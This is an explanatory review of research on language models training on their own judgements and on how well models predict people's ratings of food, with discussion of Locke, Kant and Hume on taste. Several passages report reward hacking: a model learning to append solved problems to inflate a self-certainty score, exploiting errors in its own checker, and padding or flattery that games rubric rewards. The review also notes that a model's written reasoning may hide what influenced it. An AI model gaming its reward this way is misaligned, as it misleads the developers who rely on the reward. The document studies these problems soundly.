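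| Training signal | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| The model's own votes | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, voting did almost as well as training on true answers, and Intuitor did only slightly worse. Intuitor also improved the model's coding more than training on true answers did, although all the training problems were in mathematics. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Intuitor raised the MATH500 score from 67.4% to 77.0%, slightly above the 75.8% from training on true answers.

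Some of these gains have little to do with better reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, largely because before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 61.8% on MATH500 after ten training steps, and further training did not raise that score.

Intuitor was also sensitive to its training setup. With the original settings, larger models solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues fixed this with a simpler prompt, smaller updates and more samples per problem. In another test, a frozen copy of the starting model calculated the self-certainty scores. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with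 the model.

### Rise and fall

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two related rewards for confidence. The table shows MATH500 scores during training on self-certainty. Before this training, the Math model had trained on a lot of mathematics, and the Instruct model had learned to follow instructions.

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
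|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Two of the models improved at first and then fell below their starting scores. The Instruct model got worse from the beginning, while the Math model kept improving.

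The other rewards produced more varied results. One that measures confidence by the entropy, or spread, of the token probabilities raised Qwen3-4B from 59.1% to 78.8% by step 80. The claim in the paper's summary that performance falls below that of the untrained model is therefore too general. Zhao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-3B stayed near its best score during two passes through the same training problems with Intuitor. Differences in software and settings may explain the disagreement.

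To find out where the early gains came from, Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers by whether they were correct and whether they were in the required format. In the first 20 steps, the number of correct answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288. But the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the model had mostly learned to present answers it could already find. By step 40 it had 261 correct answers. (The paper's text says 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own breakdown.)

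Training also made the models use fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often mark a change of mind. In one example, before entropy training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder of a polynomial division, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached its output limit. After 40 steps of training, it gave the correct answer briefly. After 80 steps, it used a shortcut and gave the wrong answer, −5x + 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training first corrects underconfidence and then causes overconfidence.

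He et al. found a similar rise and fall with five intrinsic rewards, including majority voting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on majority votes worked at least as well as training on true answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. Changing the settings mostly affected when the decline began. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

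Training failed in different ways depending on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote answers that were too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards that average confidence over tokens encouraged repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Training deteriorated more slowly with voting and self-certainty as rewards.

### When confidence tracks correctness

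The theory of sharpening predicts that the result depends on whether the answers the model was already most likely to give were right. He et al. tested this by training the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding its confidence. In 22 cases the training only made the model more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

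The effect on other problems was less predictable. When He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, it became more certain of its mistakes but also began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The researchers explain that the increase in confidence spreads to other problems and helps wherever the model already leaned towards the right answer.

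He et al. also measured how many steps of self-training each model went through before almost none of its rewards matched those an answer key would have given. In the fastest version of the test, this took between 14 and 195 steps, depending on the model. Models that took longer to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, so a short run of self-training, which needs no answer key, could help developers choose a model to train.

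Self-training was more stable with fewer problems. Over 600 steps, a model that trained on its own majority answers to 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while models that trained on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues think that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. When they trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, it learned those answers, yet its scores on two maths competitions still improved. Training on 40 competition problems just before answering them also raised accuracy without a collapse. Training on small sets suits a developer who wants better results on particular questions, but it can't continue to improve a model indefinitely.

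Training kept working for longer when the model judged something easier to check than to solve. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model wrote solutions and then judged them right or wrong in a separate prompt. Training on these judgements worked much better than rewarding confidence. At around step 200 the model began to exploit errors in its own checking, but the checking recovered and the true success rate kept rising. The success rate of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

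He and colleagues classify this as external feedback, because calculation can show whether a solution is right. But the reward came from the same model that wrote the solutions, so it was still self-assessment. The experiment suggests that self-assessment can support longer training when the text contains everything the judge needs. Even then, the version without instruction training succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

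### Repeated rounds and lost variety

Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters repeatedly filter their own answers to school maths problems and train on those that passed. The generation-verification gap, which is the improvement from filtering, shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. When the models judged answers by the probability they assigned to "Correct" instead of by a written verdict, the gap nearly vanished after one round. Some of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from putting answers in the required format.

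The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of k answers to a question was right. That rate rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large. The exam example shows how both can happen. On the 30 questions where the model starts with a 40% chance of being right, ten attempts would include a correct answer more than 99% of the time. After complete sharpening, all ten would be wrong. The average score goes up, but the model can no longer find some answers that it used to find occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognise rare correct answers, so training on its own judgements makes it stop producing them.

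Losing variety would matter even more for cookie recipes, because there is no single right answer. If a model writes crisp recipes 60% of the time and chewy ones 40%, sharpening could leave it writing only crisp ones. People who prefer chewy cookies would be worse off, and later filtering could not recover recipes the model had stopped writing.

### Tasks without right answers

Intrinsic rewards don't suit recipes well. A model's recipes for the same dish rarely match in full, so voting among them doesn't work, and a reward for confidence would favour the most predictable text. Developers instead ask the model to score or compare its own answers. He et al. left these general methods out of their study, so its results on collapse don't directly apply to them.

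In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early version with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example evaluations of answers. The model had written the evaluations itself, but they kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5 for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. It scored every answer three times, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the results. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. The improved model then wrote and scored a new set of answers for another round of training.

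After one round of self-training, the model beat its earlier version in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%, with GPT-4 as an outside judge and the rest ties. After a second round, it beat the first-round version in 47.7% of comparisons and lost 12.5%. Its judgements also matched human rankings better than before. Mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later adapted the method to mathematics by having the model judge each step of its reasoning.

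The improvement also depended on people and other models. People supplied the first examples and rankings, a separate model generated the new prompts, and Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training. The main evidence of success came from GPT-4, which may share the model's preferences. The researchers also ran a human comparison, but they were the raters.

### Keeping the critic tied to checkable tasks

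The Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-judgement on a much larger scale in Kimi K2, a model with more than a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model trained on creative writing and open-ended questions. The model wrote several responses to a prompt, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs. The critic followed written rubrics, which covered the company's general values, known ways of cheating the reward, and instructions that people wrote for particular kinds of request. It could weigh most of these rules against its own judgement of quality. Before this stage, the critic had trained on existing preference data.

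Moonshot AI tries to keep the critic accurate by continuing to train it on tasks with checkable answers. If Kimi K2 writes two solutions to a maths problem, an answer key shows which one is right, and training adjusts the critic to agree. The same critic then compares work that has no answer key, such as two short stories. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's own summary, gives maths and competition coding as examples of checkable tasks, and writing a research report as one that usually isn't.

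The maths problems give the critic external feedback, but only about mathematics. Training on them could make it better at checking other work, for example at noticing when a story contradicts itself. They provide no information about whether readers find the story moving. If the critic wrongly prefers ornate prose, learning to reject bad algebra won't directly correct this preference, and training on the critic's judgements will make the model's prose more ornate. The human-written rubrics could correct the preference, but only if their authors had anticipated it.

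Newer systems check the reward itself more carefully. *Reward Engine* (2026), which covers open-ended tool-use tasks, tests a reward against counterexamples before relying on it. Any repair must also pass the earlier tests, and the reward then stays fixed while the system uses it to choose among candidate outputs. *AMARIS* (2026) instead revises its rubrics during training. A model checks for signs of cheating, such as flattery, padding or stuffing an answer with words from the rubric, and decides whether the rubric needs a repair or a higher standard. For example, if a rubric rewarded recipes for mentioning texture, a model could describe every cookie as "perfectly crisp" without changing the ingredients. Either system might catch this because the trick is visible in the text, but a recipe that gives plausible reasons to expect crisp cookies and still produces soft ones would be much harder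 to catch.

Human ratings of finished models are only indirect evidence about these methods. A later version, Kimi K2.6, ranked well against comparable models in human preference tests, but it had also changed in many other ways. To isolate the effect of the critic, developers would have to train two models that differ only in whether they use the self-critique reward, then ask people to compare their outputs without knowing which model produced which.

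## Whether taste can be learned from descriptions

Training a critic on mathematics does not teach it what people enjoy eating. Language models learn that mostly from descriptions, such as recipes, restaurant reviews and complaints about food. Philosophers have long argued about whether descriptions are enough, but not always about the same ability. Experiencing a taste, predicting what people will report when they taste something, and being entitled to call it good are three different things. A model that rates cookie recipes for people to bake may only need to predict what those people will report.

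### Locke's pineapple

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke challenged anyone who thought words could convey a taste to try it with pineapple. Comparing pineapple to familiar tastes helps someone who remembers them, but Locke thought a person could learn its actual taste only by eating it. He also told of a blind man who studied books about colour, announced that he now understood scarlet, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

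Locke's argument is about the experience of tasting pineapple. By that argument, a language model is worse off than a person who has never eaten one, because it has no remembered tastes to build on. But a model could lack the experience entirely and still predict that people will call pineapple sweet and sharp, because so many of them have written that it is.

*Taste and Acquaintance* (Meskin and Robson, 2015) describes a more extreme case, an expert called Bland Mary who has read everything about the science of taste but has eaten only bland food. Philosophers disagree about what she could know before her first taste of salt. Even if she couldn't know what salt tastes like, she could predict from a soup's salt content that diners would find it too salty.

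### Being entitled to call something good

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes someone who lists the ingredients of a dish and points out that Kant likes every one of them. Kant replies that he is "deaf to all these arguments" and will judge the dish with his own tongue and palate. He uses the example to explain judgements of beauty, which he says must come from a person's own pleasure. If someone gets no pleasure from a poem, neither a hundred admirers nor critics' rules can give that person grounds to call it beautiful.

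That excludes a model with no feelings of pleasure only from making what Kant calls a judgement of taste. Kant accepts that people can compare many such judgements and conclude that all tulips are beautiful, but he classes this conclusion as a logical judgement rather than one of taste. A model's forecast that most people will like a cookie resembles the conclusion about tulips. So does the average score from a sensory panel, since Kant also denies that a judgement of taste can rest on a collection of votes. A food company can still use either to predict whether its cookies will sell.

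Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle is a modern version of Kant's demand. It holds, in the wording quoted by the philosopher Robert Hopkins, that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and can pass from one person to another only within very narrow limits. It still has supporters, including Sauchelli in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023).

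Everyday speech seems to follow a similar rule. Dilip Ninan points out in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates* that if someone tells you the crème caramel is delicious, you assume they have tasted it. So a model that calls its own recipe delicious is using a word that normally implies the speaker has tasted the food.

Meskin and Robson doubt that this habit of speech reveals anything about knowledge. It is odd to say "this tastes delicious" before tasting a dish, but normal to say "this will taste delicious". The speaker knows the same things in both cases, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why the first remark is odd. A model could likewise say that people will enjoy a cookie without implying that it has tasted one.

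David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" compares a good critic to someone with a delicate palate, and ties good judgement to practice and comparison. This raises a problem for language models, which have only practised predicting words and lack the practice a baker gets with every batch.

### Taking someone else's word for it

Meskin and Robson argue that people can learn how food tastes from what others say about it. Otherwise, restaurant reviews would make little sense, and water companies would have little reason to employ professional tasters. They think this is possible even though people differ in what they can taste, partly for genetic reasons, and some are much more sensitive to certain bitter substances than others. Colour vision also varies, and we still believe a friend who says her new car is red. One of them has unusual colour vision and regularly relies on other people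 to identify light pink and green.

A more serious problem is that people are bad at describing flavours precisely. Meskin and Robson cite research by Adrienne Lehrer in which ordinary drinkers described wines for partners to identify, and the partners did no better than chance. People were also no better at matching wines to their own earlier descriptions than to someone else's. Meskin and Robson reply that most remarks about food are much simpler, such as that a cake is sweet or a chilli is hot, and that ordinary people can make these reliably.

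If they are right, a model can learn from reviews that a cookie was sweet, and perhaps that it was too sweet for most people, but much less about exactly how it tasted. Their argument also depends on somebody having tasted the food, so it hardly applies to a recipe nobody has baked.

### What text conveys about the senses

Locke's story about the blind man probably underestimates what people can learn from language. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* that research on people blind from birth suggests they can acquire a rich understanding of colour by talking with others. But blind people have other senses, including touch, through which they can learn about the shapes and surfaces that sighted people see. A model trained only on text has no senses, so it is a stricter test of what language can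 convey.

Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or tastes would seem to people, using only written descriptions. Each prompt included three examples of human ratings, and the researchers averaged ten answers for every pair. The table gives the highest correlations they highlight, all from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

| What people compared | What the models read | Correlation with people |
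|---|---|---|
| Pitch of musical notes | Frequencies in hertz | 0.92 |
| Loudness of tones | Decibels | 0.89 |
| Colours | Numerical colour codes | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | Phonetic symbols | 0.57 |
| Tastes | Names of flavours | 0.54 |
| Sounds of instruments | Names of instruments | 0.42 |

The models did best when the description was a number. Tones of 74.1 and 74.6 decibels are closer in loudness than tones of 71.1 and 74.6, and a model can work this out without knowing what loudness is like. For pitch, it also helps to know that notes an octave apart sound alike to Western listeners, which books on music theory explain. GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when the researchers asked it to justify its answers. The word "quinine" contains no measurement, so a model has to rely on what people have written about quinine's bitterness.

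The model's correlation of 0.57 for consonants is about as good as anyone could expect, because people's own ratings were inconsistent. When Marjieh and colleagues compared one half of the human ratings with the other, the correlation was only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. They had no such figure for taste, so the model's correlation of 0.54 is harder to interpret. Its ratings accounted for about 29% of the variation in the human taste data.

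The taste test was also small, with 45 pairs drawn from ten flavours, including salt, sugar, an acid, MSG and an artificial sweetener. The human data came from an older experiment that recorded how often people mistook one flavour for another. A model could predict those mistakes well without predicting which flavours people enjoy.

Marjieh and colleagues also had people and models choose names for 330 colours from a list of 15. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 used them for different shades when prompted in Russian, much as Russian speakers do. In English, it called 46 of the colours turquoise, while people chose that name for 15. The models had apparently learned the colour categories that speakers of each language use, but not always the boundaries between them.

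### Which senses are hardest

A larger study by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Some ratings covered a word's general meaning, such as how positive or exciting it is. Others covered how strongly people experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions with different parts of the body. One question, for example, was how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it.

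The researchers measured how closely each model's ratings agreed with those of individual people, and compared this with how closely people agreed with each other. The table shows the difference in standard deviations. A negative number means that a model agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other.

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good or bad | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
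| Experienced by sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Experienced by taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Experienced by smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |

All four models did well at judging how positive a word is, but three did very badly on taste and smell. GPT-4 matched human agreement on four of the six senses, including taste, while the other models did not reach that level on any. When the researchers compared which words the models and people rated alike, the two Google models matched people about equally poorly on the senses and on bodily actions. The two OpenAI models did worse on actions than on the senses, perhaps because people seldom describe movements in writing. People may also seldom write down some kitchen knowledge, such as how a dough should feel when it is ready.

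The paper's title is too sweeping to describe GPT-4, which came very close to human agreement on taste without tasting anything. But the question was easy in one respect, because it was about how strongly people connect a word with tasting. A model can answer it by knowing that "lemon" should score high and "justice" low, without knowing what a lemon tastes like or whether people would want one in a cookie.

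Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images as well as text helped GPT-4, which improved most over GPT-3.5 on qualities closely related to sight. How closely a quality related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement. The figure was about 26% when they compared Google's Gemini, which had also trained on images, with the text-only PaLM. Marjieh and colleagues found no such pattern. In their tests, GPT-4's advantage over the average of the older models was about the same for colours (0.15) as for taste and pitch (both 0.16), so they credit better training on text.

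Training on images probably doesn't explain GPT-4's result on taste. How much people experience something by taste is almost uncorrelated with how much they experience it by sight (0.01), and Gemini remained far from human agreement on taste despite its training on images. OpenAI has published too little about how GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 for outsiders to identify the cause. Newer models haven't always done better. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings were more like people's than those of the later GPT-4o, and that every model differed from people more than people differed from each other.

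### Teaching a model with human ratings

If descriptions leave gaps, developers can train a model directly on people's ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words. The ratings covered six senses and five kinds of bodily action. They tested the model on 1,572 words.

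Before training, the model's ratings correlated only weakly with people's, and for sight the correlation was slightly negative. After training, the correlation was above 0.8 for seven of the eleven qualities. Taste rose the least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Most words have nothing to do with eating, so people rated nearly all of them below 1 out of 5 for taste, and the model had few differences to learn from. The model might have learned much more from ratings of several thousand foods.

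The model also learned more than a list of scores. A version trained on Dutch ratings became much better at rating English words, and it improved on bodily actions even though it was trained only on the senses. But a version trained on sensory ratings in a question-and-answer format improved very little at giving ratings itself. Training on people's judgements in one form may not help with another. A model that learns to rate how strong foods taste might still be no better at choosing between two recipes.

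These gains came from external feedback, so they don't show that a model can get better at judging taste by assessing its own outputs. But they weaken the claim that a system must be able to taste to predict what people will report, because the trained model had no more sensory experience than before.

Ratings may also make models look more like people than they are, because the question tells the model which sense to consider. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models instead listed the properties of abstract concepts, and their lists differed greatly from those of people, who draw heavily on their senses and feelings. The researchers also looked inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models and found features related to sensory and emotional experience. A model may therefore contain information about the senses that it doesn't use unless someone asks for it. If so, a developer who wants a recipe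 checked for texture should ask about texture, not just for a mark out of ten.

### Lemons and new combinations

To say that lemons are sour, a model only has to repeat what many people have written from their experience of tasting them. It can answer correctly even if, as Locke's view suggests, it doesn't know what sourness is like.

It is much harder to know whether lemon will work with miso and rye in a cookie. With 500 ingredients, there are nearly 21 million possible sets of three, even before varying the amounts. People can't have described more than a small fraction of them. Three of the flavours in Marjieh and colleagues' taste test were mixtures with sugar, but those are among the simplest combinations, and the test didn't measure whether anyone liked them.

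Locke thought that words could convey a new combination to someone who already knew its parts. A description could teach a sighted person who had never seen a rainbow what one looks like, but it couldn't teach a blind man. Similarly, a cook who has tasted lemon, miso and rye can try to imagine them together. A model has to work from patterns in text, such as reports that sugar softens sourness or that miso makes caramel taste richer. It may guess well from these patterns, but the three flavours together may not taste the way their pairings suggest.

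The recipe also leaves some of the taste undecided. In *The Tastes of a Recipe*, Bordini (2020) imagines a family in Naples that has made pizza the same way since 1800, with the same oven and tomatoes from the same farm. Changes in the climate and soil have altered the ingredients, so the pizza now tastes quite different although the recipe is the same. Bordini suggests that tastes belong first to the dishes people make, and that a recipe gets its taste from them. On that view, a model that rates a cookie recipe no one has baked is predicting a taste the recipe doesn't have yet.

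## Predicting how food will taste from its ingredients

To find out whether a cookie tastes the way a model predicted, someone has to bake it and ask people to taste it. Food companies do this with sensory panels. Researchers have recently begun to give models the ingredients of foods that panels have already tasted and compare the models' predictions with the panels' ratings.

### How a sensory panel works

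Some panels consist of people who have shown they can taste small differences. *Development and nutritional evaluation of an extruded grain amaranth-instant porridge* describes one at a Tanzanian university. Researchers gave 50 women taste and smell tests, including a triangle test, in which a person has to pick the odd one out of three samples, two of them identical. The 30 who stayed on the panel attended two sessions on the qualities they would rate and how to use the scale.

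Other panels consist of ordinary customers. In *Characterization of Black Lime (Citrus × aurantiifolia) Powder*, 46 untrained people who regularly ate cookies rated several versions of a shortbread on appearance, colour, aroma, taste, texture and overall acceptability, each from 1 ("dislike very much") to 9 ("like very much").

Panel organisers try to make sure that only the food affects the ratings. They label samples with random three-digit codes, because a name like "low sugar" could influence people. They vary the order of the samples, since position may affect a rating, and tasters rinse their mouths with water between samples. To measure the effect of a brand, *Relationship Between Brand Presence and Emotions on Overall Acceptance and Purchase Intent* had the same people taste chicken noodle soups twice, two weeks apart, once without knowing the brands and once knowing them. Each of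 its panels had at least 110 people.

All this is expensive. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) puts the price at $2,100 for a 20-person university panel and $18,000 to $85,000 for consumer tests by an outside company. Many small food companies rely on three to five of their own employees instead.

### Brownies that nobody baked

In an early study, *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, Torrico (2025) used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT suggested a standard brownie recipe, and Torrico wrote 14 variations on it. For each of the 15 recipes, one prompt told the model to pretend it was tasting the brownie and to describe the experience without mentioning the ingredients. A second prompt gave the model only that description and asked for a quality score from 0 to 10. The table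 shows six of the 15 scores.

| Change to the standard recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Citric acid in place of sugar | 9.5 |
| Corn flour, stevia, olive oil and lecithin in place of flour, sugar, butter and eggs | 9.5 |
| Worm meal in place of eggs | 9.0 |
| Fish oil in place of butter | 8.5 |
| Corn starch, citric acid, fish oil and worm meal in place of flour, sugar, butter and eggs | 8.5 |

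All 15 scores were between 8.5 and 9.5. One brownie replaced sugar with citric acid, the acid that makes lemons sour. It was 20% citric acid, compared with roughly 5% for lemon juice, yet it scored as well as the standard brownie. Average scores fell slightly as the changes became stranger, from 9.4 for brownies with only the amounts changed to 9.1 for those with common substitutes and 8.9 for those with strange substitutes, but Torrico found no statistically significant difference.

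Torrico suggests that the model was positive because most writing about food is favourable. The two-step method may have contributed, because the model scored a description that left out the ingredients. But the description of the citric acid brownie contained the fewest positive words of the 15, and the model still gave it 9.5. Nobody baked or tasted any of the brownies, and Torrico recommends testing them with a trained panel.

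### Predictions compared with panel results

*What can large language models do for sustainable food?* compared models' predictions about food with the ratings of people who had eaten it. The ratings came from NECTAR, a nonprofit that runs tastings of plant-based products, and covered 41 products, each rated by at least 100 American omnivores. The researchers formed 495 pairs of similar products, such as two burgers, where the panel had found a clear difference in one of seven qualities. Six language models read the ingredients and nutrition facts and predicted which product people had rated higher.

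The researchers measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picked the product that people rated higher. Guessing would score 0.5. They also tested a simple rule based on the nutrition label, which predicted that the product with more sodium for its weight would taste saltier, the one with more protein would taste meatier, and so on. For overall satisfaction and willingness to buy, the rule used the average of fat and sodium. The table compares this rule with OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the six models overall.

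| Quality | o1-preview | Nutrition rule |
|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Overall satisfaction | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Willingness to buy | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sweetness | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Juiciness | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Greasiness | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Saltiness | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Meatiness | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The model did much better than the rule only on meatiness, which has little to do with how much protein a product contains. On overall satisfaction, three of the other models scored about 0.4, which is worse than guessing. For the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in overall satisfaction, o1-preview was right 81% of the time, while the rule, which anyone can calculate from a nutrition label, was right 86% of the time.

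The models did somewhat better with home cooking. The researchers collected 500 pairs of recipes from the website Food.com that had similar ingredients but clearly different user ratings. GPT-4o picked the higher-rated recipe 64% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 63% and o1-preview 60%. The other three models did not clearly beat guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy was 85% on the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in rating. The models might have seen these ratings in training, so the researchers added 58 pairs from another site, published behind a paywall after the models' release. Accuracy was similar, so memorized ratings can't fully explain the results.

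The models also favoured meat. When only one of the two recipes was vegetarian, they were less accurate if people had preferred that one. They were least accurate when both were vegetarian. Website ratings are weaker evidence than a panel's, because people who rate a recipe online chose it themselves and may have changed it.

Of the study's three prediction tasks, overall accuracy was highest on the one where people chose dishes from an imaginary restaurant's menu without eating them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 73% of the time which of two dishes people would order more often. Like the model, these people had only the text to go on. It may be easier to predict what sounds good to a reader than what tastes good to someone eating it.

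### TasteBench

Thomas and colleagues built a much larger test, TasteBench, from NECTAR's later tastings. It covers 215 plant-based products in 24 categories, including burgers, milk and mozzarella, with more than 21,000 consumer evaluations. Pairing each product with every other one in its category gives 935 pairs. The earlier study used only pairs the panel had clearly separated, while TasteBench also includes close calls, so accuracy in the two studies isn't directly comparable.

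TasteBench also differs in its target, which is the product people found more similar to the animal version, such as a beef burger or cow's milk, not the one they liked more. Someone might enjoy an oat milk because it doesn't taste like cow's milk. Thomas and colleagues cite research that found that similarity is an important reason people like such products, but this doesn't apply to a chocolate chip cookie, which doesn't imitate anything.

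| Predictor | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| Best single model trained on panel ratings | 0.618 |
| Qwen 3.5, a language model | 0.630 |
| Median single panellist | 0.650 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model | 0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro combined with a trained model | 0.683 |
| Reliability ceiling | 0.825 |

The two language models worked from ingredient lists and photographs, with no examples of past ratings. The combined predictor adds a statistical model trained on panel ratings of other products, so part of its accuracy comes from external feedback. The statistical model estimates how much each difference between two products matters, whether in nutrition, ingredients, chemical composition or appearance.

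Gemini's score of 0.654 may be slightly too high, because Thomas and colleagues tried seven combinations of inputs and put the most accurate one in their main results. When they added nutrition facts to the ingredients and photographs, Gemini scored 0.625. It scored 0.639 in a later run with the original inputs, and they report that about 29% of its choices changed between runs.

#### Why tasters disagree

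The median panellist's score of 0.650 seems low for someone who has eaten the food. Thomas and colleagues calculated it by comparing each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Individual tasters agreed very little, scoring 0.077 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who had tasted the same two products ranked them the same way only about 55% of the time.

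The average of many such ratings can still be fairly reliable. If 60% of people would find burger A more like beef than burger B, one taster chosen at random has a 60% chance of picking A, but a majority of 101 tasters would pick A about 98% of the time. Thomas and colleagues checked the reliability of the real averages by splitting the panel in half and comparing the two halves' rankings. This gave 0.825, which they use as a reliability ceiling, the best score a predictor can be expected to reach when the human ratings are inconsistent.

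Gemini's score is therefore close to that of one taster, and about halfway between guessing and the ceiling. The taster had the advantage of having eaten the food, but was reporting a personal reaction, not predicting the group's average. A person who tried to predict that average might do better than 0.650.

Thomas and colleagues also say that the combined predictor matches a panel of about two people. That comparison uses its score of 0.683 on all 935 pairs, although each panellist had rated only some of the products in a category. On the pairs that panellists had rated, the predictor scored 0.661. The margin of error is more than five points either way, so the predictor can't be distinguished from a single taster.

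#### Where the predictions fail

Accuracy varied a lot between categories. The combined predictor scored 0.83 for milk and 0.80 for burgers, but 0.53 for bacon and 0.33 for nuggets. Most categories have ten products or fewer, so these figures are rough. Milk supplies 153 of the 935 pairs, and weighting every category equally lowers the overall score from 0.683 to 0.641.

A company that wants to find its best recipe needs more than good average accuracy. The combined predictor put the panel's top product first in only seven of the 24 categories, though random picks would be right in about three. In milk, one of its most accurate categories, it placed the panel's favourite ninth out of 18.

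Thomas and colleagues estimate how much a company could gain by making only the most promising recipes. If predictions and true ratings both follow a bell curve, then choosing the top 5% of candidates raises the average rating by a proportion of

gain = 2.06 · (σ/μ) · ρ

where σ/μ is the spread of the true ratings divided by their average, and ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. For burgers, the spread is 0.19 and the correlation 0.81, which gives a gain of about 32%. With the paper's figures for bacon, the gain would be only 9%. For nuggets, the correlation is negative, so the company would end up with recipes about 9% worse than average. These estimates also assume that the candidates vary as much as products in shops do, which a model's drafts may not.

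#### Whether the model recognised the products

A model could do well at this task by recognising a famous burger and recalling its reviews. Thomas and colleagues removed brand names from the ingredient lists and used photographs of plated food, but Gemini still identified a specific product in its written reasoning for 12.5% of pairs. It wasn't significantly more accurate on those pairs.

The researchers then told Gemini to consider only composition and appearance. Mentions of brands fell from 10.8% of pairs to 1.7%, while accuracy hardly changed, from 0.639 to 0.634. This suggests that brand recognition wasn't important. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influenced its answer, and Thomas and colleagues accept that Gemini may still have used a product's reputation without mentioning it.

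### Why ingredients don't add up

One part of TasteBench tested whether better chemical information would improve the predictions. It described the products' ingredients using each of three programs that classify single molecules as sweet, bitter, sour or umami (savoury) with 84% to 90% accuracy. The choice of program made no clear difference to the rankings, so knowing how each component tastes apparently does little to help predict how the finished food will taste.

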